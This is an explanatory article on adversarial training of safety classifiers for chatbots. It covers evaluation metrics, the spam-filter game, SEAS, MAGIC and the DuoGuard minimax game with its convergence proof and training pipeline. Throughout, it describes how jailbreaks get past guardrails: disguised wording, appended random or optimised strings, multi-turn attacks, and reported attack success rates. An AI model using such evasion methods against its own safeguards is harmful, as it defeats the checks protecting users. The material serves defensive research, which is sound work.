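# Training safety classifiers against an adapting generator, and deciding whether they keep learning after release

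## Safety classifiers, adversarial training and how they are judged

A safety classifier is a model that labels a text as harmful or harmless so that a larger system can act on the label. In a chatbot, it works beside the large language model that writes the replies. It can read the user's prompt before the language model receives it and the drafted reply before the user does. It is often far smaller than the model it protects. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024), in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, put a classifier with 66 million parameters in front of language models with about 7 billion. A small classifier takes little compute to run, and its developer can update it without changing the language model.

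Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's thinking on severe risks. It distinguishes refusal training, which changes the model, from a classifier that outputs a probability of harm, which is part of the monitoring around the model. It argues for using both, so that an attacker has two defences to defeat.

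### From score to action

Suppose a gardener asks, "How do I kill the weeds between my paving stones without hurting the dog?" The classifier gives the prompt a score between 0 and 1, say 0.34, probably raised a little by the words "kill" and "hurting". This is below the operator's threshold of 0.5, so the prompt goes to the language model, which suggests boiling water and a stiff brush. The classifier then scores the answer 0.03, which is also below the threshold, so the gardener sees it.

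With a threshold of 0.3 and the same classifier, the system would have flagged the score of 0.34 and taken whatever action the operator had attached to flags, such as refusing, showing a warning or queuing the case for human review. The word *guardrail* covers the classifier, the threshold and the action together, and any of the three may be the reason a gardener gets a refusal.

### Why disguised requests get through

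A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a system's safeguards and get an answer the developer meant to withhold. The harmful request may be framed as role-play, written in another language, or placed next to a string of nonsense.

A classifier learns whatever features separate harmful from harmless text in its training data, and in ordinary abusive text the easiest feature to learn is vocabulary. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) measured how well a classifier works when people avoid that vocabulary. They trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier passed as safe. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each, and averaged 4.56.

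A second group of workers wrote offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of these messages, against 2.6% of the first batch written to deceive. The deceptive messages used "not" about twice as often and relied more on figures of speech and knowledge of the world. One included the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. A classifier trained mostly on insults has few examples from which to learn to detect such messages.

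### Counting the errors

In this invented example, a tester runs 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts through a classifier and counts the outcomes at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, let through | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 895 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 285 | 615 |

At the middle threshold, *unsafe recall*, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *benign pass rate*, the share of harmless texts that it lets through, is 855 out of 900, or 95%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct: 80 out of 125, or 64%. *F1* combines precision *P* and recall *R* in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

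$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

If 10% of prompts are harmful, flagging every prompt would give perfect recall, a precision of 10% and an F1 of only 0.18. Researchers often multiply F1 by 100, so 0.71 appears as 71.

Each of these figures applies to a single threshold. To compare classifiers before choosing a threshold, a tester can plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the *area under the precision-recall curve*. A crude estimate multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adds the results. The three rows give 0.50 × 0.91, 0.30 × 0.64 and 0.15 × 0.25, and flagging every prompt adds 0.05 × 0.10, for a total of about 0.69. Random guessing would score about 0.10, the share of harmful prompts in the test.

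Precision, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve all depend on the proportion of harmful texts in the test set. Dinan and colleagues tested on nine safe messages for every offensive one. With that mix, a classifier that catches 80% of harmful prompts and passes 95% of benign ones has a precision of 64%. If only 10 prompts in 1,000 are harmful, the same classifier flags 8 harmful prompts and about 50 harmless ones, and its precision falls to 14%. A service where a much larger share of users are harmless should therefore expect worse precision from the same classifier.

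*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets past the target within a stated number of tries. If the classifier is the only target and the attacker gets one try, the rate is 20%, from the 20 misses in 100. If the attacker then rewords each of the 80 blocked requests four more times and 30 of them get through at least once, the rate rises to 50%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

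Researchers differ on what an attack must defeat and how many tries it gets, so an attack success rate means little without the number of tries. Kim and colleagues count a success only when a prompt passes the classifier and the language model then gives a harmful answer. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model, through multi-turn conversations. Individual attack prompts succeeded 50.7% of the time, but the success rate was 94.9% when they counted a harmful request as a success if any of ten attack strategies worked on it.

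### The training loop

Adversarial training repeats two steps. First, a model or procedure called the generator produces texts meant to be misclassified. Then the developer adds the texts that the current classifier gets wrong, with correct labels, to the training data and retrains the classifier. One pass through both steps is called a round.

In static adversarial training, the developer fixes the set of attacks before training begins. In co-evolution, the generator also learns, and it and the classifier update in response to each other, so the classifier faces attacks aimed at its current weaknesses.

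This resembles a generative adversarial network, a method for producing realistic images and other data, but the resemblance is misleading. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) pairs a generator with a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data rather than the generator. Labeling is automatic because each sample's source is known. Ideally, training ends with the generator's samples matching the real data so well that the discriminator cannot tell them apart.

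A safety classifier has to separate harmful text from harmless text, and a text's origin does not determine which it is. A rewrite of a harmful request may be garbled and harmless, and a rewrite of an innocent request may be harmful. The label therefore has to come from a person or a separate judging model, and if that judge is wrong, the classifier learns the mistake. The end point also differs, because a safety classifier that can no longer tell its two classes apart is useless.

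### From spam filters to prompt shields

Designing classifiers against an adapting opponent predates chatbots. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer takes a penalty for each change to an email and gains whenever spam gets through. The paper computed the changes that would fool a standard filter with the smallest penalty, and then the best filter given that the spammer makes those changes. The test data held 481 spam emails. The standard filter missed 94 of them unaltered, and all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes missed 93.

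The result depends heavily on the assumption that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's parameters. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next filter, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter then came to treat them as innocent again.

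Dinan and colleagues had people play the spammer's role. After collecting a first batch of 1,000 deceptive messages, they retrained the classifier, asked the workers to beat the new version, and then repeated the process. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then 1.6 out of 5. The classifier from the first retraining scored an F1 of 71.8 on unseen messages from round one and 0 on messages from round two. The zero was guaranteed, because a message entered the round-two data only if that classifier had let it through.

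Round three allows a fairer comparison. In that round, a classifier trained on 1,000 deceptive messages from round one scored 32.1, while one trained on 1,000 ordinary offensive messages scored 12.3. Tripling the number of ordinary messages raised the lower score only to 13.7. So the kind of example mattered more than the number, although 32.1 is still a poor score.

On the original Wikipedia comments, three rounds of retraining raised recall from 81.5% to 86.1% but cut precision from 85.3% to 71.4%, which means more false alarms. The gains also did not fully carry over to conversation. When workers could reply within a conversation, their score rose again to 2.89, because a message such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is offensive only after certain questions.

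In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used the loop with a stricter goal, to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use. The researchers trained a classifier to catch story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and used it to filter the output of a story-writing language model. People attacked the classifier by hand and with software that helped them rewrite texts, and a program paraphrased earlier successful attacks. The researchers trained the classifier on the attacks it missed.

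Kim and colleagues trained their classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield, on a fixed set of attacks, made by appending random strings or strings optimised with little compute to existing prompts. When random strings were added to the end of the test prompts, an earlier classifier's average F1 fell from 70.5 to 47.2. Its training data included the deceptive messages people wrote in the Wikipedia-based experiment, but these had evidently done little to prepare it for random strings. The version of Adversarial Prompt Shield trained on random strings went from 73.5 to 73.4.

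The new classifier also resisted an attack that it had not trained on and that needs much more computation, in which an algorithm optimises the text appended to the prompt. This attack drew harmful answers from Falcon, a language model, in 44.9% of cases without a classifier, 41.0% with the earlier classifier and 1.3% with the new one. However, every attack in the study added text to the end of a prompt, so the results are good evidence about only that type of attack. The harmful requests also came from a collection that had supplied training examples.

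### Training the language model instead

Two recent systems use the same loop to train the protected language model itself to refuse, and use a safety classifier only as the judge.

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) built an attacking model and a target model from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts, the target answered them, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that stayed unchanged throughout, labelled the answers. The researchers then trained the attacker to favour prompts that had worked and the target to favour answers labelled safe.

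After three rounds, the target gave harmful answers to 3.12% of prompts from the original attacker, down from 54.89% at the start. Prompts from the attacker of the round before last succeeded 24.92% of the time, and those from the latest attacker succeeded 73.97% of the time. The target had become much safer against earlier attackers but was still highly vulnerable to one that had trained a little longer.

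Wen and colleagues also train the attacker and the defending model in turns, freezing one while the other learns. Their judge is another fixed classifier, Qwen3Guard. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attack success on the disguised prompts of WildGuardTest, a public test set, fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble dangerous ones, that the model answered went from 94.0% to 94.5%. Qwen3Guard both rewarded the model in training and judged whether these attacks succeeded, so some of the gain may come from harmful answers that Qwen3Guard misses. In a separate test with a different judge and stronger automated attacks, the success rate of the most effective attack fell less, from 75.0% to 54.7%.

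In another version of the method, the attacker never learned. On one set of disguised harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against this version and 19.8% against the full method, but this version answered only 81.2% of the XSTest prompts. In that comparison, training against a learning attacker reduced needless refusals but did not improve resistance to attack.

These results apply to safety classifiers only by analogy. A language model that learns to refuse has to get a whole reply right, while a classifier has to get only one label right. Both systems also hold fixed the component that adversarial training of a classifier would change.

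Dalvi and colleagues observed in 2004 that a spam filter can get worse quickly once it is in use, because spammers keep adapting after the filter has stopped learning. Developers of a safety classifier must decide whether it should stop learning at release, so that the version in use is the version people tested, or keep learning from live traffic. If it keeps learning, it can respond to new attacks sooner, but attackers then write part of its training data.

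## Writing down what the generator and the classifier each optimise

Until release, the developer controls both the classifier and the generator, and can write down exactly what each is trained to optimise. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for DuoGuard, a small safety classifier for English, French, German and Spanish. The paper also proved that a generator and a classifier that keep responding to each other settle into an equilibrium. A reader can check the proof by hand, but it covers a much narrower case than the training used for DuoGuard.

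### The objective

The game starts from a seed example, a text *x* with a label *y*, which is either harmful or harmless. The generator rewrites *x* as a new text *x̃* that should keep the label. The classifier reads *x̃* and gives each label a probability. For one seed, the objective is

$$\min_{p_\theta}\;\max_{p_\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid \tilde x)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

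and the full version averages this over all the seeds.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ | The probability that the classifier, with weights θ, gives to the label *y* after reading the rewrite |
| $p_\phi(\tilde x\mid x,y)$ | The probability that the generator, with weights φ, turns the seed into *x̃* |
| $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x\mid x,y)$ | The same probability under a fixed reference model |
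| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over rewrites drawn from the generator |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ | The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator has moved from the reference model |
| β | A positive number that sets the price of moving |

The classifier's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the true label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the average loss and the generator to increase it.

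The generator's objective also includes a penalty on its divergence from the reference model, which is the average of $\log(p_\phi/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the generator's own texts. The divergence is zero only when the two models are equally likely to write any given text, and it is infinite if the generator can write a text that the reference model never would. The classifier's probabilities do not appear in the penalty, so the penalty does not change what the classifier optimises.

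Without the penalty, the best generator would write only the text with the highest loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses the same failure in language models, called preference collapse.

(Anyone who looks up the paper should know that its main update equations print "argmax" where the text describes a minimum. The appendix and the pseudocode have the minimum, which is the version that makes sense.)

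### The generator's best response

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against an opponent who stays put. Hold the classifier fixed and write *q*(*x̃*) for the probability it gives to the true label. The generator's score is then

$$\sum_{\tilde x} p(\tilde x)\Big[-\log q(\tilde x)-\beta\log\frac{p(\tilde x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x)}\Big] \;=\; -\beta\sum_{\tilde x} p(\tilde x)\log\frac{p(\tilde x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x)\,q(\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}}$$

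The products $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,q^{-1/\beta}$ do not sum to 1, so divide each by their total, *Z*, to get a proper distribution:

$$p^*(\tilde x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x)\;q(\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}}{Z}$$

The score becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The generator cannot change $Z$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the score is highest when $p$ equals $p^*$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the same derivation for any reward. Here the reward is the classifier's loss.

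In words, take the probability of each rewrite under the reference model, multiply it by a factor that grows as the classifier does worse on that rewrite, and rescale. Suppose a harmful seed has only three possible rewrites, A, B and C:

| Rewrite | Reference probability | Classifier's probability for the true label | Best response, β = 0.01 | β = 1 | β = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | about 0 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
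| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | about 1 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

At β = 1 the products are 0.5/0.9, 0.3/0.5 and 0.2/0.1, or 0.56, 0.60 and 2.00. Dividing each by their sum, 3.16, gives the column in the table. This mix scores 1.15 after the penalty. Copying the reference model would score 0.72, and writing only C would score 0.69 because the penalty would cancel most of the gain.

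At β = 0.01 the factor is $q^{-100}$, which is $10^{100}$ for C and about $10^{30}$ for B, so the generator writes almost only C. At β = 24 the generator stays close to the reference model. If the reference probability of a text is zero, the product is zero, and the generator never produces that text, no matter how badly the classifier would do on it.

### Getting there with pairs

Nobody can compute *Z* for real texts because there are too many possible rewrites to add up. Deng and colleagues therefore train the generator with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the 2023 paper introduced. DPO adjusts a model using pairs of outputs in which one is marked as preferred.

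In the theoretical game, the preference is a probability given by the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that converts the gap between two rewards into the chance that one output beats the other. With the losses above, C beats A with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. DPO then multiplies the reference odds of C against A, which are 0.2/0.5 or 0.4, by $9^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1 the odds become 3.6, which matches the ratio of 0.63 to 0.18 in the table, allowing for rounding.

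In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that DPO and the penalised objective have the same solution. They argue that it holds only if the penalised solution makes the preferred output the more likely of the two. Between C and A, this condition is met for β below about 2.4 but not at β = 24, where C is preferred but A remains more common. A generator under a heavy penalty is supposed to keep writing A more often, although this would be a fault in a language model meant to follow people's preferences. When the preference probabilities are exact, DPO also reaches the correct odds whether or not the condition is met. The objection therefore matters little for the theoretical game.

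The pairs in the actual experiments are a bigger problem, because a rewrite that fooled the classifier and seemed to keep its label always beat one that the classifier got right. C would therefore beat A every time, rather than 90% of the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that when training treats a preference as certain, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap, and the DPO solution gives the loser zero probability relative to the winner, whatever the value of β. Training ends before the real generator reaches that solution, so its final distribution need not look like *p\**.

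### The classifier's best response

Now hold the generator fixed and consider a single text. Let *s* be the share of its appearances that come from harmful seeds, and let the classifier give it a probability *h* of being harmful. The average loss on this text is

$$-s\log h-(1-s)\log(1-h)$$

Its slope is zero when *s*/*h* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *h*), which means *h* = *s*. If the generator produces the same text 30 times from harmful seeds and 10 times from harmless ones, the best answer is 0.75. In the paper's notation, with ρ(*x*, *y*) for how often each seed occurs,

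$$p_\theta^*(y\mid\tilde x)=\frac{\sum_x \rho(x,y)\,p_\phi(\tilde x\mid x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\sum_x \rho(x,y')\,p_\phi(\tilde x\mid x,y')}$$

The "true label" is the seed's label, so the formula counts a rewrite of a harmful seed as harmful even if the rewrite has lost the harmful meaning.

The formula also implies that, in this idealised game, the generator can keep exploiting only texts that both harmful and harmless seeds can produce. Suppose A, B and C only ever come from harmful seeds. The best classifier is then certain about all three, so the loss is the same on each, and the generator's best response is to go back to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

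### What the theorem proves

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Deng and colleagues use von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove that their game has one. For a fixed classifier, the objective is concave in the generator's probabilities, because a linear term minus a convex penalty is concave. For a fixed generator, it is convex in the classifier's probabilities, because the negative logarithm is convex. The theorem also requires closed, bounded sets of strategies and a finite loss, so the proof assumes a finite number of possible texts and a minimum probability γ that the classifier must give each label. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium exists for every positive β.

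The second half of the theorem concerns whether training reaches an equilibrium. In each round, both players switch to their best response to the other's last strategy. The proof bounds how much each best response can change when the opponent's strategy changes. If the product of the two bounds is below 1, any two starting points end up closer together after two rounds, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated rounds converge to a single point. At that point, each player's strategy is the best response to the other's, so it is an equilibrium. The convergence is linear, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor every two rounds. If the product were 0.5, the distance after 20 rounds would be about a thousandth of the starting distance.

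The product is below 1 when

$$\frac{4}{\delta\,\beta\,\alpha}\;\gamma^{-1-1/\beta}<1$$

Here α is the lowest probability of any possible text, averaged over the seeds, γ is the floor on the classifier's probabilities, and δ is a lower bound on *Z*. Deng and colleagues say that a large enough β will satisfy this, but they don't work out how large. The calculation that follows uses only their definitions, but it is not theirs.

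1. Let *N* be the number of possible generated texts. Their probabilities sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/*N*. Therefore α ≤ 1/*N*.
2. The probabilities of the two labels sum to 1 and neither is below γ. Therefore γ ≤ 1/2.
3. *Z* is an average of the factors $q^{-1/\beta}$, weighted by the reference probabilities. Since *q* is at least γ, no factor exceeds $\gamma^{-1/\beta}$, and neither does *Z*. Therefore δ ≤ $\gamma^{-1/\beta}$.

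Put the most favourable values of α and δ into the condition. The powers of γ that involve β cancel, and the left-hand side is at least 4*N*/(βγ). For this to be below 1,

$$\beta>\frac{4N}{\gamma}\ge 8N$$

So β has to exceed eight times the number of texts that the generator could write. If A, B and C were the only texts, β would have to be above 24 at the very least. In that example it has to be above 120, because the classifier gives C's true label a probability of only 0.1, which means γ is at most 0.1. With β at 120, the generator's best response gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.497, 0.300 and 0.203, compared with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model.

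The generator moves just as little in larger cases. Its best response can change the probability of a text by at most a factor of $\gamma^{-1/\beta}$. With β above 4*N*/γ, this factor is less than $e^{0.092/N}$ for any γ, which is a change of about 3% when *N* is 3. Ten-word texts drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words already give an *N* of $10^{30}$. The theorem would then need a β above $8\times10^{30}$, whereas the experiments used 0.01, and no text's probability could change by even one part in $10^{31}$. Such a generator is practically identical to the reference model, so the proof covers co-evolution only when the generator barely changes.

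### A game that never settles

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and bounds of this kind are often loose, so training may also converge at much smaller values of β. However, it can fail to converge at those values, as a small invented game shows.

Suppose there are two equally common seeds, one harmful and one harmless. The generator can turn either seed into one of two vague questions, D ("How do I get rid of it quietly?") or E ("Which one works fastest?"). The reference model picks each question half the time. At equilibrium, the generator does the same, and the classifier gives both questions a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

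Suppose the classifier starts slightly away from that point, giving D a probability of 0.6 and E a probability of 0.4. To fool it, the generator should turn the harmful seed into E more often and the harmless seed into D more often. At β = 1, it does each 60% of the time. D then comes from the harmful seed only 40% of the time, so the classifier's best response is 0.4 for D and 0.6 for E. The two probabilities have swapped, and they swap again in every later round.

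In general, each round multiplies the log-odds that D is harmful by −1/β. At β = 2, the probability goes from 0.6 to 0.45 to 0.53 and approaches 0.5. At β = 0.01, each round flips the sign of the log-odds and makes them a hundred times larger, until the floor γ limits them. The classifier becomes almost certain that D is harmless, then that it is harmful, and both times wrongly predicts what the generator does next. Dalvi and colleagues' spam game alternated in much the same way.

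The proof would require β above 16 in this game, although any β above 1 is enough. The bound is therefore loose, but it cannot be extended to 0.01 without further assumptions.

DuoGuard's training may not have cycled in this way. Its classifier trains on misclassified texts from earlier rounds as well as the latest ones, and its generator makes only one pass over the pairs in each round. Both probably reduce such swings, but the theorem doesn't cover this kind of training.

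### What an equilibrium would be worth

Deng and colleagues interpret equilibrium as the classifier doing its best to detect all possible harmful inputs. The objective supports a weaker claim. Let *v* be the generator's score at equilibrium, penalty included. By definition no other way of rewriting the seeds scores more than *v* against the equilibrium classifier. Moving the penalty to the other side gives, for any rewriter *p*,

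$$\text{average loss against } p\;\le\; v+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The guarantee is strong for texts that the reference model would plausibly write and weakens as an attacker moves away from them. Suppose an attacker always turns a given seed into the same prompt of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.01. The prompt then has a reference probability of $10^{-100}$, and the divergence is about 230. At β = 0.01, the bound for that seed allows 2.3 of extra loss, so even if the seed's share of *v* were zero, the classifier might give the true label a probability of only 0.1. At β = 24, the bound allows about 5,500 of extra loss, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

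A small β makes the equilibrium useful, but the proof that training reaches it requires a very large β.

A small β also creates a problem, because the generator can then concentrate on the most ambiguous texts with little penalty. In the game with D and E, the classifier is guessing at equilibrium, and no classifier could do better on those two questions. Equilibrium therefore does not guarantee high accuracy.

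The bound also covers only rewrites of the seeds. It does not cover harmful requests unlike any seed, or text to which the reference model assigns zero probability, since the divergence is then infinite. Random strings, which badly weakened an earlier classifier in Kim and colleagues' tests, are very improbable under a model of ordinary language, but people attacking a released system face no penalty for improbable text.

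*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem with a stronger guarantee. It considers a game between an attacker who writes prompts and a language model that replies. At equilibrium, the model's reply to any prompt is safe, at least according to the reward model that scores the replies. The language model can always refuse, which scores zero, so its equilibrium score cannot be below zero. If some prompt still drew an unsafe reply with a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the pair would not be in equilibrium.

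The argument does not carry over to a safety classifier, because a classifier has no equivalent of a refusal to fall back on. It would misclassify every harmless text if it flagged everything, and every harmful text if it passed everything. Liu and colleagues also assume that play reaches equilibrium, though they acknowledge that reaching it exactly is difficult in practice.

### Probabilities in the proof, weights in the training

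Another gap would remain even if the right β were easy to find. In the proof, the classifier can set its probability for each text separately. But DuoGuard's classifier uses the same weights, about half a billion of them, for every text, so changing them to correct one answer changes other answers too.

Sharing parameters across texts lets a classifier recognise a harmful text it has never seen. It also produces errors that the generator can find, on texts where what the classifier learned from other texts gives the wrong answer. The theorem instead treats the classifier as a table with a separate row for each text, where filling in one row has no effect on the others. It therefore leaves out generalisation, which is the main reason for training a classifier against a generator.

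The loss is convex in the classifier's probabilities but not necessarily in a neural network's weights, so von Neumann's theorem no longer applies. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014, had the same problem. In their convergence proof, the generator's distribution is updated directly and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. They pointed out that real training changes weights instead, that this creates multiple critical points (places where the slope is zero and training can stall), and that their networks had no theoretical guarantees. They used the networks anyway because they worked well.

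Later theory hasn't closed the gap. According to a survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), games between neural networks usually lack the convex-concave structure, and alternating updates can cycle or stop at points that may not be equilibria. We therefore need experiments to tell whether training DuoGuard against its generator made it a better classifier.

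## Running the training rounds

DuoGuard's classifier starts as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small multilingual language model that Deng and colleagues adapted to output twelve probabilities instead of words. Each is the probability that a text falls into one category of harm, such as hate, self-harm or jailbreak prompts. The text counts as harmful if the highest probability exceeds a threshold, for example 0.5. The generator has to write harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, so it starts as Dolphin, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without the usual training to refuse.

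A round has six steps:

1. The generator writes eight rewrites of each seed example in a target language.
2. Filters remove rewrites that have probably lost the seed's label or are unusable for other reasons.
3. The current classifier labels the remaining rewrites.
4. The rewrites it gets wrong join the training pool under the seed's label.
5. A new classifier trains on the enlarged pool.
6. The generator trains on pairs of rewrites, one that fooled the old classifier and one that did worse.

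### The seed data

The pool begins with about 2.06 million labelled texts from public datasets, including toxic comments, prompts written to test chatbots and ordinary conversations with them. English makes up 81.4%, French 8.9%, Spanish 5.2% and German 4.5%. Deng and colleagues removed duplicates and any text that overlapped with the test sets.

They also tried to stop the classifier from relying on keywords. They included medical and legal questions as harmless examples, and reduced the number of posts containing "kill" or "suicide" in a collection of Reddit posts about suicide. They removed all of that collection's "non-suicidal" posts, because a post can be non-suicidal and still harmful.

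Every rewrite takes its label from a seed, so mistakes in the seed data spread. BeaverTails, one of the sources of DuoGuard's seed data, has three workers' judgements on each pair of prompt and response. DuoGuard labels the prompt harmful if any of the three judged the pair "unsafe". A harmless question that got a dangerous answer can therefore be labelled harmful, and the generator may then write more like it.

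### One harmless seed

Suppose the seed is the gardener's question about killing weeds without hurting the dog, and the target language is German. The generator's instructions ask for a new harmless prompt in the same domain and tone, of similar length and suited to German speakers. (Harmful seeds have their own version of the instructions.) This is looser than translation, so a question about weeds can become one about rats. Here are eight invented results, translated back into English:

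| Rewrite | Harm score, 1 to 5 | Classifier's probability of harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kills moss on a terrace for good? | 1 | 0.71 | Joins the pool as harmless |
| How do I poison the rats in the compost and keep the cat safe? | 2 | 0.88 | Joins the pool as harmless |
| How do I keep slugs off the lettuce without harming hedgehogs? | 1 | 0.12 | Classified correctly, not added |
| How do I clear ivy from a wall without damaging the plaster? | 1 | 0.08 | Classified correctly, not added |
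| What could I feed next door's dog so that it stops barking forever? | 5 | 0.93 | Fails the harm score |
| How do I make next door's hedge die without anyone suspecting me? | 4 | 0.30 | Fails the harm score |
| A 400-character story about a neglected garden | – | – | Too long |
| I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | – | – | Refusal |

The harm score comes from the original Dolphin model, which stays the same while the generator changes. To be kept, a rewrite must score 2 or less if its seed is harmless and 3 or more if its seed is harmful. The length filter removes any rewrite more than 200 characters longer or shorter than its seed.

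The refusal filter matters most for harmful seeds. A refusal is harmless text, so a good classifier passes it. Without the filter, the program would record a refusal from a harmful seed as a missed harmful text, and the generator could learn to "fool" the classifier by refusing to write anything.

The question about next door's dog has the reverse problem. It is harmful but inherits its seed's harmless label, so the classifier's correct flag counts as an error. Without the harm score, the question would enter the pool and train the next classifier to let such questions through.

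From this seed, the next classifier gets two new examples, both harmless questions about killing something. The seed data badly needed such examples. On four French test sets, Deng and colleagues found that the false alarms of a classifier trained only on the seed data clustered near a probability of 1 and its misses near 0. An operator can't fix such errors by moving the threshold a little.

### Four levels of preference

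For the generator's training, the program sorts the rewrites of each seed into four levels:

| | Classifier disagrees with the seed's label | Classifier agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm score fits the seed's label** | Level 1: preferred | Level 2: dispreferred |
| **Harm score does not fit** | Level 3: dispreferred | Level 4: unused |

A training pair has a Level 1 rewrite as the winner and a Level 2 rewrite of the same seed as the loser. In the example, the moss question could be the winner and the slug question the loser. If a seed has no Level 2 rewrite, a Level 3 rewrite can be the loser, which teaches the generator to keep the label. A seed without a Level 1 rewrite produces no pair.

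Because of this ordering, the generator often isn't trained directly on rewrites that lose their label. The question about next door's dog is at Level 3, and it isn't used in training because Level 2 rewrites were available. The pairs also don't reflect how badly the classifier did, so the moss question at 0.71 and the rat question at 0.88 count equally.

Direct preference optimisation then trains the generator for one pass over the pairs. The generator's learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, is a hundredth of the classifier's. The β of 0.01 would allow the generator to move far from the reference model, but a single pass at such a low learning rate probably keeps it much closer.

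The generator is also always one classifier behind. It learns from the errors of the classifier that labelled the rewrites, but its next rewrites go to a new classifier that has already trained on those errors. The generator can still do well if the new classifier has similar weaknesses, but if retraining has changed the weaknesses, some of what it learned no longer applies.

### What a round costs

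Deng and colleagues report that training the classifier took about 10 hours, generating rewrites took 48 and training the generator took 16, on clusters of Nvidia H100 processors. If the steps run one after another, a round takes about 74 hours, roughly two-thirds of it spent generating rewrites. Many of those rewrites go unused, because only the ones that pass the filters and are misclassified are added to the classifier's pool.

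One experiment compared adding all the rewrites from the first round to the training data with adding only the selected ones. The classifier's average F1 was 63.3 with the seed data alone, 64.1 with all the rewrites added, and 70.8 with only the selected ones added. Discarding most of the rewrites therefore seems worthwhile, although the experiment does not separate the benefit of removing bad rewrites from that of removing easy ones.

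### The results

The finished classifier averages an F1 of 74.9 on six English test sets, against 63.4 for Llama Guard 3 8B, a Meta classifier with sixteen times as many parameters. The smaller classifier takes 16.47 milliseconds per input, against 58.88 for Llama Guard 3 8B, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast, though the paper claims more than 4.5. Other small classifiers scored much lower, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 averaging 45.2 and Google's 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma averaging 43.1.

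The average hides large differences between the test sets:

| English test set | DuoGuard 0.5B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | −6.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | −8.2 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | +16.1 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | +16.0 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | +43.2 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | +8.0 |
| **Average** | **74.9** | **63.4** | **+11.5** |

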